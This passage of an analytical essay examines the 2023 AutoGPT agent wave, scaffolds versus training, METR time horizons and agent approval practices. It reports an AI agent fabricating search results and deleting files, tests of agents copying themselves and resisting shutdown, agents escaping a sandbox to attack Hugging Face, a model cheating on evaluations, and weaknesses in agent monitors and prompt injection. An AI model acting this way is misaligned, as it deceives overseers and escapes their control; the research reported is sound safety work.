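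Underestimating an agent's ability can lead to the same carelessness as thinking it harmless. Christiano warned in 2023 that developers who try to be cautious can still fail if they wrongly believe that a system can't tell a test from the real world or can't get around human control. He considered this one of the easiest ways for safety precautions to break down. OpenAI's isolation of its agents did break down in July 2026, but METR's findings don't connect that to anything people had concluded from AutoGPT three years earlier.

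Nearly all these statements come from people who study AI professionally or worry about it in their spare time, and they were the least likely to be reassured by an agent's failure. People who tried AutoGPT once and gave up when it went in circles had more reason to stop paying attention, and less reason to write down why.

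## Whether the wave changed the pace of agent development

Zvi's hopes and Herd's fears both depend on AutoGPT and BabyAGI having changed what people built afterwards. Christiano doubted that they had, writing in 2023 that tools such as LangChain and AutoGPT had caught on before they worked and that developers had invented them independently several times. If he was right, the wave made little difference in either direction, because someone else would soon have published similar tools and the models would still have been too weak to make them useful.

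Christiano gave another example, chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered the technique independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. He thought it didn't spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well.

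He also distrusted claims that any single event had sped up AI a lot, since progress depends on researchers, hardware, money, customers and ideas, among other things. When people described their most extreme worries about new products or bursts of publicity, the effects they claimed seemed to him to total "way more than 100%" of the variation in pace. He expected general tricks to matter less than the tedious work of building a product for one particular use.

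The dates from spring 2023 support his point about independent invention. Nakajima tweeted about his agent four days before Richards uploaded AutoGPT. AgentGPT's developers were already working on agents for companies' internal tools. VentureBeat reported that by mid-April HyperWrite, a startup that makes a writing assistant, had shown an experimental agent that could use websites much as a person does. LangChain had popularized simpler agents before any of these projects appeared, as Sequoia Capital noted. If Richards had kept AutoGPT to himself, the public would probably have had a GPT-4 agent within days.

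It's harder to say what would have happened without the whole wave. AgentGPT's developers released their program when they did because AutoGPT and BabyAGI were so popular, so the releases weren't fully independent. Several people could have had the same idea without it becoming popular that April.

### What people would have built anyway

A comment under Christiano's post argues that the effect on pace should be the main question, ahead of his points about readable plans and clawback. Being the first to do something others would have done anyway has quite different effects from doing something nobody else would have tried. The commenter applied this to evaluators who copy ChaosGPT, but the same test works for AutoGPT, where it means asking how much the release sped up agent development.

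The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance what other people will try, so some cases are unclear. Expectations can also mislead people. If every large AI company builds a dangerous agent because it expects the others to, each can truthfully say that someone would have done it anyway, even though they could all have held back. The commenter didn't think this applied to ChaosGPT, because some individual was going to build it whatever the companies did.

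Without the wave, the first public program to run GPT-4 in a loop would probably have appeared only days or weeks later. Widespread interest in agents among developers might have come months later, though that is a guess. Reliable agents didn't arrive until the second half of 2024, and the wave sped up their development only if they would have come later without something the volunteers did or inspired.

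### Attention, money and Karpathy's remarks

The agents certainly set off a burst of activity. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an overview from April 2023, reports that within two weeks people had built clones, extensions, frameworks, visual toolkits and ChatGPT plugins. They were trying the agents on market research, software testing and reviews of scientific papers. BabyAGI had grown to about 800 lines of code, and AutoGPT had about 7,300.

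By the end of 2023 most people had abandoned both programs, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025). The volunteers may have learned things they later used elsewhere, but the number of people who bookmarked AutoGPT in April is a poor measure of how many were still working on agents a year later.

Investment is even harder to interpret. Sequoia Capital ended its article on agents by asking readers what they were building, so at least one large investor was looking for companies to fund. It also wrote that it was unclear how useful the agents were for real tasks. Even a complete list of investments in agent companies would be weak evidence of the wave's effect, because AutoGPT came out 16 days after GPT-4 and four months after ChatGPT. Those two products gave investors plenty of reason to fund AI companies,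 including ones that built agents.

Andrej Karpathy's reaction is the best evidence that the wave reached the large companies. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was working there in April 2023 when he called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering, three days after Richards uploaded AutoGPT. In the full post, reprinted in the newsletter Everyday AI (2023), he wrote that "1 GPT call is just like 1 instruction on a computer." A programmer can therefore string calls together into a program, using prompts to define the tools and the loop and to move data in and out of the model's limited memory.

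A prominent researcher at OpenAI posted about the agents almost immediately and took the idea seriously, but the post doesn't show that OpenAI changed its plans. Other researchers were less impressed. Jim Fan of Nvidia called AutoGPT a fun experiment and "nothing more", and warned that people had cherry-picked most of the impressive demonstrations.

Karpathy's opinion of agents later changed a lot, in both directions. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. He complained that they lacked intelligence, couldn't use computers properly and didn't remember what people told them. Five months later, Fortune (2026) reported that he was in a "state of psychosis" trying to work out what agents could now do, and that one was running the lights, heating and security in his home. One person's remarks are weak evidence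 about the pace of a whole field, and his mostly reflected the quality of the agents he had at the time.

Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released agents of their own, such as the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Jules.

### Gains from scaffolds

The volunteers worked on scaffolds because they couldn't retrain GPT-4. Their effect on the pace of agent development therefore depends a lot on whether later gains came from better scaffolds or from better training.

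In late 2023 there was a good case for scaffolds. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and small amounts of further training. Because different papers used different tests, they converted each improvement into a common unit:

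compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A technique's gain is C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as training with five times the computing power. Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5 on some test, and some had a gain above 20. When a technique needed further training, this typically took less than 1 percent of the computing power used in the original training.

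Their figure for agents comes from Language Agent Tree Search, a scaffold that tries several sequences of actions, judges them using test results and the model's own criticism, and continues with the most promising. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with this scaffold beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt that included a few solved examples. Davidson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power to train GPT-4, so the scaffold improved results by more than a tenfold increase in training computing power would have. But it also made each problem about 80 times as expensive to run.

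This looks inconsistent with AutoGPT's results on GAIA, where it did worse than plain GPT-4 on the medium-difficulty questions. Feedback may explain the difference. An agent can run a short program to find out whether it works, but it often has no outside check on its market research or business plan.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any individual estimate. A gain of 10 on programming problems doesn't make GPT-3.5 as good as GPT-4 at everything else. They gave no figure for many scaffolds because a model without a scaffold can't play Minecraft or run a chemistry experiment at all, so there is no baseline for comparison.

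METR (2024) compared scaffold improvements with training more directly. It tested a series of agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a mixed set of moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 after its main training run raised agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then tried different prompts, better tools and more computing power per task, which raised performance by less. METR's staff were professionals who knew the tasks well, so this result suggests that volunteers were unlikely to make GPT-4 into a good agent by improving the software around it.

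### The shift in training

According to Lee, later agents succeeded where AutoGPT had failed because companies changed how they trained models. Before 2024, they spent most of their computing power training models to predict human writing, which is a form of imitation. Lee illustrates the weakness of imitation with an experiment from around 2009, in which the computer scientist Stephane Ross trained a neural network to copy his play in a go-kart video game.

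Ross was a good player and mostly stayed in the middle of the track, so the network's training data had few examples of how to get back from the edge. When the network drifted slightly off course, it was in a situation it had less training for, which made another mistake more likely. Before long it drove off the track. Ross and his advisor, Drew Bagnell, called these compounding errors. They reduced the problem by letting the network drive while Ross supplied the correct steering, so that it learned how to recover from its own mistakes.

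Lee thinks something similar happened to AutoGPT. Human writing contains few examples of an AI agent discovering that it has spent ten steps on the wrong task. This would help explain why the 2023 agents' errors came in clusters, though Lee doesn't test the idea.

People couldn't correct every mistake a language model might make, so the companies needed automatic feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics and programming problems because ordinary software can check the answers. As training went on, the model wrote longer reasoning before answering. Reinforcement learning also works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so it became more useful as models improved.

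Eric Simons, chief executive of StackBlitz, the company behind the app-building tool Bolt.new, told an interviewer that the company had tried to build a product of this kind in early 2024 but found that the models couldn't write accurate enough code. It tried again with new models in mid-2024 and decided that it could build a product around them. The developers and the idea were much the same both times, so the new models probably made the difference.

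That counts against the view that the wave made useful agents arrive much sooner. It also counts against the idea that volunteers frightened AI companies into a race, because the volunteers weren't close to overtaking them. The wave may still have shown the companies how many people wanted agents and led them to train models to be agents sooner. But the companies also had their own reasons to train models on mathematics and code, and chatbots benefited from the same training.

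### Whether scaffolds matter now

Researchers still disagree about how much scaffolds contribute. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the recent improvement in practice came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It criticizes METR for testing models in its own software, which it says is almost certainly worse.

METR (2026) measured the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete in Claude Code and Codex, and found that they did no better than in METR's own default scaffolds. One of those scaffolds is a plain ReAct loop, the published method that AutoGPT had adapted, so a design from before the wave was still competitive on METR's tasks three years later. Claude Code might nevertheless be much better for ordinary users, who care about things those tasks don't capture, such as how easily they can interrupt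 and correct the agent.

Other tests do show large effects. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records how models perform in different scaffolds, and concluded that the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit both models that reason better and software that gives them lasting files, reusable procedures and ways to check their work. But the survey organizes other people's research and doesn't measure how much each contributed.

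### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports two scores for the same model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The two results used different software around the model and different reasoning settings, "max" for the lower score and "high" for the higher one.

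ARC Prize keeps its standard scaffold plain so that it treats every company's models alike. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and compresses the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI had found a similar effect that July with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's scaffold at the time threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. AutoGPT had lost its older history in much the same way.

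| Model and reasoning setting | Score in the standard scaffold | Score with reasoning kept and history compressed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores come from OpenAI and are for the public games, whereas ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable. The scaffold made a large difference for both models. With the better scaffold, Astra did well even with its reasoning setting at "none". That run cost $23,457, less than the $26,098 for Astra's best run in the standard scaffold.

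Training mattered at least as much as the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that scaffold. So the newer model added about 55 points, and the better scaffold added another 36 at the same reasoning setting.

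A change to ordinary software took a model from failing many of the games to nearly perfect play, but this isn't an agent overhang in Zvi's sense, which is a gap that nobody has closed yet. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex and had trained its models to work with them. The comparison mainly shows that someone who tests a model in the wrong scaffold can badly underestimate it. That is still a safety problem if evaluators do it, or if a company does it when deciding what precautions to take.

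The comparison also shows how much the division of labor has changed. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly as a chatbot, and volunteers wrote the software that made it an agent. For Astra, OpenAI designed both the model and the features that keep its memory intact, so part of the apparent gain from the scaffold comes from preserving something the model learned to rely on. Outsiders can switch those features on but can't read the reasoning they preserve. The standard scaffold stores the agent's memory in notes that people can inspect, as Christiano wanted, but it performs considerably worse.

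Volunteers may have less left to write in any case. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and the model wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with moving guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols.

None of this rules out an overhang on other tasks. A score of 99.9 percent leaves no room to measure further improvement, and ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work.

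### How quickly time horizons have grown

METR's time horizons are the longest record of progress in agents. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

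| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The dates are release dates, except for Claude Mythos Preview, which is dated by METR's evaluation in March 2026. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, or one doubling every four and a half months. Growth sped up over time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a little slower pace, with a doubling about every four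 months.

The recent numbers are much less certain than they look in the table. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and the first four rows predate that correction. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR gave a best estimate of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. The set also has few very long tasks. A METR researcher, replying under *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was already beyond what METR could measure accurately, but thought the differences between models were generally real. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, and its June result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating.

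### Why this doesn't settle the clawback

Christiano expected early work on agents to slow later progress, but progress has sped up since 2024. This does not necessarily mean that he was wrong or that early work on agents built momentum.

But clawback depends on how fast progress would have been without the wave, and nobody can observe that. If horizons would have doubled every 80 days after 2024 without the 2023 agents, the wave slowed later progress, as Christiano predicted. If they would have doubled every 100 days, the wave sped it up. The 89-day doubling time METR measured is compatible with both cases. The new training methods arrived in the same period and could easily have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

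METR's series is also poorly suited to detecting this effect. Any easy improvements that volunteers used up would have been to scaffolds, but METR mostly tests models in simple scaffolds of its own, so its results depend mainly on the models.

Researchers could get better evidence by running the original GPT-4 on one fixed set of tasks in the best scaffolds from each year since 2023. If GPT-4 did far better in the 2026 scaffolds than in AutoGPT, there was a real overhang in 2023 and the volunteers left most of it in place. If nearly all the improvement came in the first few months and later scaffolds added little despite much more investment, that would fit Christiano's picture of easy gains running out. The test would be imperfect, because developers wrote the later scaffolds for later models, and GPT-4 might use them badly.

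Comparing different kinds of work might also help. If clawback is real, agents should have improved more slowly after 2024 in areas where hobbyists had made early progress than in areas hobbyists had ignored. This comparison is difficult because hobbyists and companies both preferred programming, where software can check the results and reinforcement learning later worked best.

The most useful evidence would be the AI companies' internal records showing when each one began working on agents, how many people it assigned, and whether those decisions changed after March 2023. If OpenAI and Anthropic had planned their agents before AutoGPT appeared, the little-difference view would be mostly right. If either company moved people or computing power to agents in April 2023 because of what the volunteers had done, the wave affected the pace in a way that GitHub stars can't measure.

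## Whether researchers and governments used the warning

Zvi hoped that weak agents would give people early warnings and time to correct their mistakes, but an early failure helps only if someone acts on it. One way to check for this is to see whether later safety research and rules cite AutoGPT, BabyAGI or AgentGPT for something they would otherwise have lacked.

One test of whether regulators or researchers used the warning is whether their rule or paper would have been different without the 2023 agents. A rule that required an approval step and was justified by accidents in continuous mode would pass. A paper that mentions AutoGPT only in a list of five agents, to show that agents exist, would fail because it would have been much the same without AutoGPT. The test misses some influence, since people can learn from a program's failures without citing its GitHub page, and laws rarely cite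 their sources. Failing the test is therefore only weak evidence that nobody used the warning, though passing it is good evidence that somebody did.

### What evaluators already knew

Researchers were already testing models for dangerous abilities before AutoGPT was released. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), about tests of GPT-4 and Claude, came out on 17 March, thirteen days before Richards uploaded AutoGPT. Beth Barnes, who worked on the tests at ARC Evals (METR's former name), explained that the team was checking whether models could gain resources independently and evade human oversight. She didn't think the models of the time could pose very large risks, but she thought this could change quickly.

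For these tests, ARC Evals had put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The team gave the agent a rented server, a little money and an account with a language model API, then tested whether it could make more money, copy itself and become harder to shut down. AutoGPT used essentially the same design, though the goals in these tests were much more worrying.

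The team had also seen one of AutoGPT's typical failures in an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The task was to edit the agent's own scaffold so that the prompt would show how much room the model had left for text. One instance of the model prompted another to find where the code already handled this. The second instance searched the file and got a blank result, but reported that it had found matches and returned a made-up summary of them. The model also tended to delete every file on the server.

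So evaluators already knew that agents invent results and that these can mislead the rest of the system. They also knew not to infer too much from an agent's harmlessness. In their view, the models' limited capability was the only reason to feel safe, since the models weren't refusing to do dangerous things.

AutoGPT may still have helped the evaluators in a way that citations wouldn't show. They worried that describing their methods would teach other people to build agents, and they judged this risk against what companies and the public were already doing. Once anyone could download AutoGPT, a description of ARC's simple loop would have taught people very little. That should have made it easier to publish the details and transcripts that Christiano wanted to share, although nobody involved has given this as the reason for publishing them.

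### Proposals to regulate the most capable models

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for models that might pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes.

The paper cites AutoGPT in three places. One is a poor fit because it supports a claim that developers are training models to use a mouse and keyboard, but AutoGPT's developers trained no model and their program worked through text commands. The paper also lists AutoGPT with LangChain as an example of building a model into a larger program, and cites it again when explaining why a model's risks can change after its release.

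That explanation is close to the most useful lesson of the 2023 agents, since nobody had to retest GPT-4 when volunteers built AutoGPT around it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to watch what customers build on their APIs and to repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months. They also recommended an incident-reporting system and said developers should be able to withdraw a model at short notice.

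But AutoGPT was only one example in the paper, which had enough other support for these recommendations to make the same argument without it. The paper points out that users can improve a released model by training it further on their own data or just by asking it to reason step by step. It takes the term "capabilities overhang", for abilities that users discover only after release, from a newsletter published in 2022. Its example of a dangerous agent comes from chemists who connected a language model to the internet and a remote-controlled laboratory. The chemists reported that the system did not always refuse to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The paper cites ARC's March update on how to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability.

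It also isn't clear that the proposed rules would have applied to AutoGPT. As one option, the paper suggests exempting any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which it describes as perhaps more than any developer had used. GPT-4 would then probably have been exempt, and OpenAI could have decided for itself whether to reassess the model when AutoGPT came out. Richards and his contributors would have had no duties because they hadn't trained a model. Putting the duty on the company makes sense because it can afford the tests and cut off access. But if a company's duty depends only on how it trained the model, a new scaffold can make the model more dangerous without creating any new duty.

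Governments were working on AI policy that spring, but not obviously because of AutoGPT. The UK's white paper on regulating AI, one of the measures Anderljung and colleagues cite, came out on 29 March, the day before Richards uploaded AutoGPT. The UK announced £100 million for an expert taskforce on 24 April, when AutoGPT was at its most popular, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were reason enough for that. On 19 April Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, told a congressional committee that the United States needed a licensing system for AI. He talked about large models, the computing power that goes into them and the trained models that companies release openly. AutoGPT was openly released, but it was a scaffold and contained no model, so it fell outside what he described.

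### OpenAI's practices for agents

OpenAI, which supplied AutoGPT's models, was better placed than anyone to learn from the program. In December 2023 it published a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, that recommends seven practices. AutoGPT had crude versions of several of them:

| Practice | What Shavit and colleagues recommend | What AutoGPT had |
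|---|---|---|
| Testing for the task | Test each subtask, then the whole job in realistic conditions | A warning that it might do badly at complex business tasks |
| Limits and approval | Have a person approve high-stakes actions, and stop long runs until someone restarts them | Approval by default, which continuous mode turned off |
| Safe defaults | Have the agent choose the least disruptive action and ask when the goal is unclear | An instruction never to seek the user's help |
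| Readable activity | Show the user the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions | Written "thoughts" and commands |
| Automatic monitoring | Have a second AI system check the agent's reasoning and actions | An optional step in which the same model criticized its own proposal |
| Traceability | Give each agent an identifier that leads back to a person | An API key that identified the account to OpenAI |
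| Shutdown | Let the user stop the agent and any agents it has started, with a plan for unfinished work | An "exit" command at the approval step |

The resemblance doesn't show that the practices came from AutoGPT. Shavit and colleagues don't mention AutoGPT, BabyAGI or AgentGPT in the text or in their 63 references. They cite legal scholarship for keeping a "human in the loop", and research on chain of thought for readable reasoning. Both were available before March 2023.

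The paper could have used evidence from the 2023 agents. For example, it warns that a person who has to approve many actions quickly will stop thinking about each one, and it cites an academic article on human oversight. AutoGPT was a striking example of this risk, since it let users approve ten commands after seeing only one.

AutoGPT would also have been a hard case for the account of responsibility in "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems." The paper divides responsibility among the developer of the model, the "system deployer" that builds and operates the agent, and the user. AutoGPT's volunteers built the agent but didn't operate it, and users ran it on their own computers. The paper allows for several parties sharing a role, but it leaves to later work the question of how to split the duties, which was the main question for AutoGPT.

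"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" uses a made-up example of an accident. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The public had been experimenting with agents for eight months when the paper came out, but there may have been no real accident that illustrated the risk as well. This is a problem for Zvi's argument, because failures that do little damage also leave rule-makers with little evidence to cite. Anyone writing rules for agents today would more naturally cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

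OpenAI did learn from people who were building agents, but not from the famous projects. Shavit and colleagues describe an early customer who was using GPT-4 to build an agent for troubleshooting Amazon's cloud services. The customer tested the agent's information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. Shavit and colleagues recommend this approach because small errors add up over a long task. The excitement over AutoGPT may have led this customer to try building an agent, but the customer was a professional working on one well-defined job.

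Writing a warning down doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, either. The white paper warns that existing sandboxes, the sealed-off environments for running untrusted programs, might not contain highly capable agents. OpenAI published this warning two and a half years before its own agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

One safety study, *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023), used records of AutoGPT's runs to develop a monitor that can stop an unsafe agent. Three of the study's researchers had AutoGPT's support. The other researchers who tested AutoGPT that year mostly wanted to know whether it could do its tasks.

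### How Zvi's forecasts turned out

Perhaps people made little use of the warning because it was too hard to interpret in 2023. Zvi's forecasts are a way to check this, since he based them on what anyone could see that April. He apologized for mostly leaving out dates, which makes the forecasts harder to prove wrong, and expected to change his mind about a lot of them by the end of May. Some are easy to score:

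| Forecast from April 2023 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents like AutoGPT will stay severely limited in the short term, and "overhyped" will be a fair description | AutoGPT answered 1 of 245 medium-difficulty questions on GAIA, and most people had abandoned it by the end of the year | Right |
| Early improvements won't lead to a string of major incidents or accomplishments | The known damage was slight and so were the achievements | Right, as far as anyone knows |
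| The most successful agents will be less general and stick to bounded tasks | Several leading companies' agents specialize in programming | Mostly right |
| Economically important effects will start with a model like GPT-4.5 or, if that takes long, in about a year | Coding agents that professionals could rely on came into wide use during 2025 | About a year early |
| Agents based on GPT-5 will be much more robust | METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to over 3.5 hours for GPT-5 | Right |

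Zvi also correctly expected prompt injection to be a major problem. He thought anyone who ignored it and let an agent browse freely or read their email would very probably regret it. Anderljung and colleagues were already warning about it in July 2023. Shavit and colleagues expected hijacking to be a significant challenge, but none of their seven practices covers it. They also pointed out that text capable of hijacking an agent might hijack the AI system monitoring it, in which case the attack would go unreported.

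The claim about regret looks too strong. Willison, who knows the risk well, was still running coding agents unsupervised in 2025 and hadn't come to harm. One careful expert isn't a fair sample of users, and victims might not notice that their data had been stolen. But if most people who took this risk had regretted it, so many experienced developers probably wouldn't have kept taking it.

The clearest miss was Zvi's forecast that by the end of 2023 people would have "set loose" agents on the internet that nobody could control or shut down. OpenAI could stop any agent that depended on its API, and the GPT-4 agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested were far from able to keep themselves running. OpenAI couldn't have stopped an agent using an open-weight model, but most such models were much weaker, and the company renting out the server could still have shut the agent down. Somebody may have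 left such an agent running unnoticed, but that would hardly count as the event Zvi described.

His most pessimistic forecast was about testing a model on the level of GPT-5. He thought the most likely outcome was that evaluators would find something everyone had previously considered a reason not to release it, and that the people involved would then announce safeguards, change their standards and release it anyway. He also said, correctly, that the evaluators' job would no longer be trivial. By June 2026, METR was struggling to measure a model that cheated on its tests.

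It is harder to say whether companies lowered their standards after testing. To show that one did, a critic would need the standard it set before the test, the result, and the standard it applied when it released the model. Outside reviews supply only part of this. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That month METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. So evaluators do find problems, as Zvi expected. But a weakness in a monitoring system isn't evidence that Anthropic had lowered a standard, and the review of Claude Opus 4.6 came out a month after the model did, too late for outsiders to use it in judging the release decision.

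ARC Evals had wanted from the beginning to prevent this kind of dispute. It planned for companies to agree, before anyone ran a test, on which result would count as dangerous and what precautions they would then take. Zvi was asking for the same thing when he challenged people to name in advance what would make them worry. But some results depended on a person's judgment of whether the agent had completed its task, so a company could still dispute a verdict it disliked.

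## Whether running agents unsupervised became normal because of 2023

The fear that AutoGPT would get people used to leaving AI unsupervised combines two claims. The first is that running agents without approving each action became common, which usage data can now help to check. The second is that the 2023 agents caused this. Even if the first is true, people may have stopped approving every step simply because agents had become good enough to leave alone.

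"Unsupervised" can also mean several things. Someone who no longer approves each action may still watch the screen and interrupt, may have another program check the actions, or may leave the agent unmonitored. AutoGPT's continuous mode allowed all three, but it came with no automatic check.

### Approval settings since AutoGPT

AutoGPT asked for approval by default, and in February 2026 Claude Code, one of the leading coding agents, still required users to approve each action unless they changed its settings. Its option for skipping approval was called "--dangerously-skip-permissions", a warning like the skull AutoGPT's developers put next to continuous mode.

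Other kinds of agents were less strict. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Browser agents generally asked for approval only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Users of two of them, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, couldn't easily step in until the task was finished. On business platforms, an event such as a new email could start a preconfigured agent with nobody present. AutoGPT's developers had advised against running it without approval, but by 2025 companies were selling unsupervised operation as a feature.

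Claude Code's default changed to auto mode in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the same default to most of its Claude apps.

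| Agent | What happens before an action, by default |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT, 2023 | The user approves every command |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | The user approves sensitive steps, such as a purchase |
| Comet, 2025 | The agent proceeds without approval |
| Claude Code, until August 2026 | The user approves every action |
| Claude Code on individual and team plans, from August 14, 2026 | An automatic check approves or blocks the action |

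### How often people let agents run alone

AutoGPT's users could turn approval off with one word, so default settings don't show how often people ran agents unsupervised. The best usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions. Among people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

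That increase may partly reflect who keeps using the product. Anthropic published the study on February 18, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People so committed to coding with an agent may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The numbers could also mean that users let the agent go further wrong before they notice. Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and in early January only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

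Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. But Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic can't see what happens in its customers' software. OpenAI had the same difficulty with AutoGPT in 2023.

By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62 percent of users had at some time used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Running a coding agent without approving its actions had become common, though most people did not yet do it most of the time. The evidence for other kinds of work is much weaker. Anthropic has data only on its own models, and nearly half of the actions it examined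 were in software engineering.

### How much protection approval gave

People who worried about continuous mode assumed that a user who is asked to approve every command will stop a bad one. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of the requests they see. Most requests are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

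In a test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a practice environment. Once in each session, it replaced an ordinary request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

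Anthropic was defending a product decision, and the testers weren't risking their own files, so real users may do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and Shavit and colleagues had warned of this kind of inattention in 2023. Willison, who has no stake in the product, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps isn't safe. But he pointed out that the automatic check still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he worried more about prompt injection.

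Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test that risk. None of the firm's 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But the firm had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who worked on the current ones might do better.

These results make continuous mode look less reckless than it seemed in 2023, at least compared with approving each command. A user who spent an hour approving AutoGPT's commands was probably not checking most of them, but was at the computer and could notice when something had gone badly wrong.

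### What developers disclose about testing

When a person no longer checks each action, more depends on how well the developer tested the agent beforehand. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents they studied, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety document about the agent itself. For the others, developers published nothing on safety or relied on documents about the underlying model.

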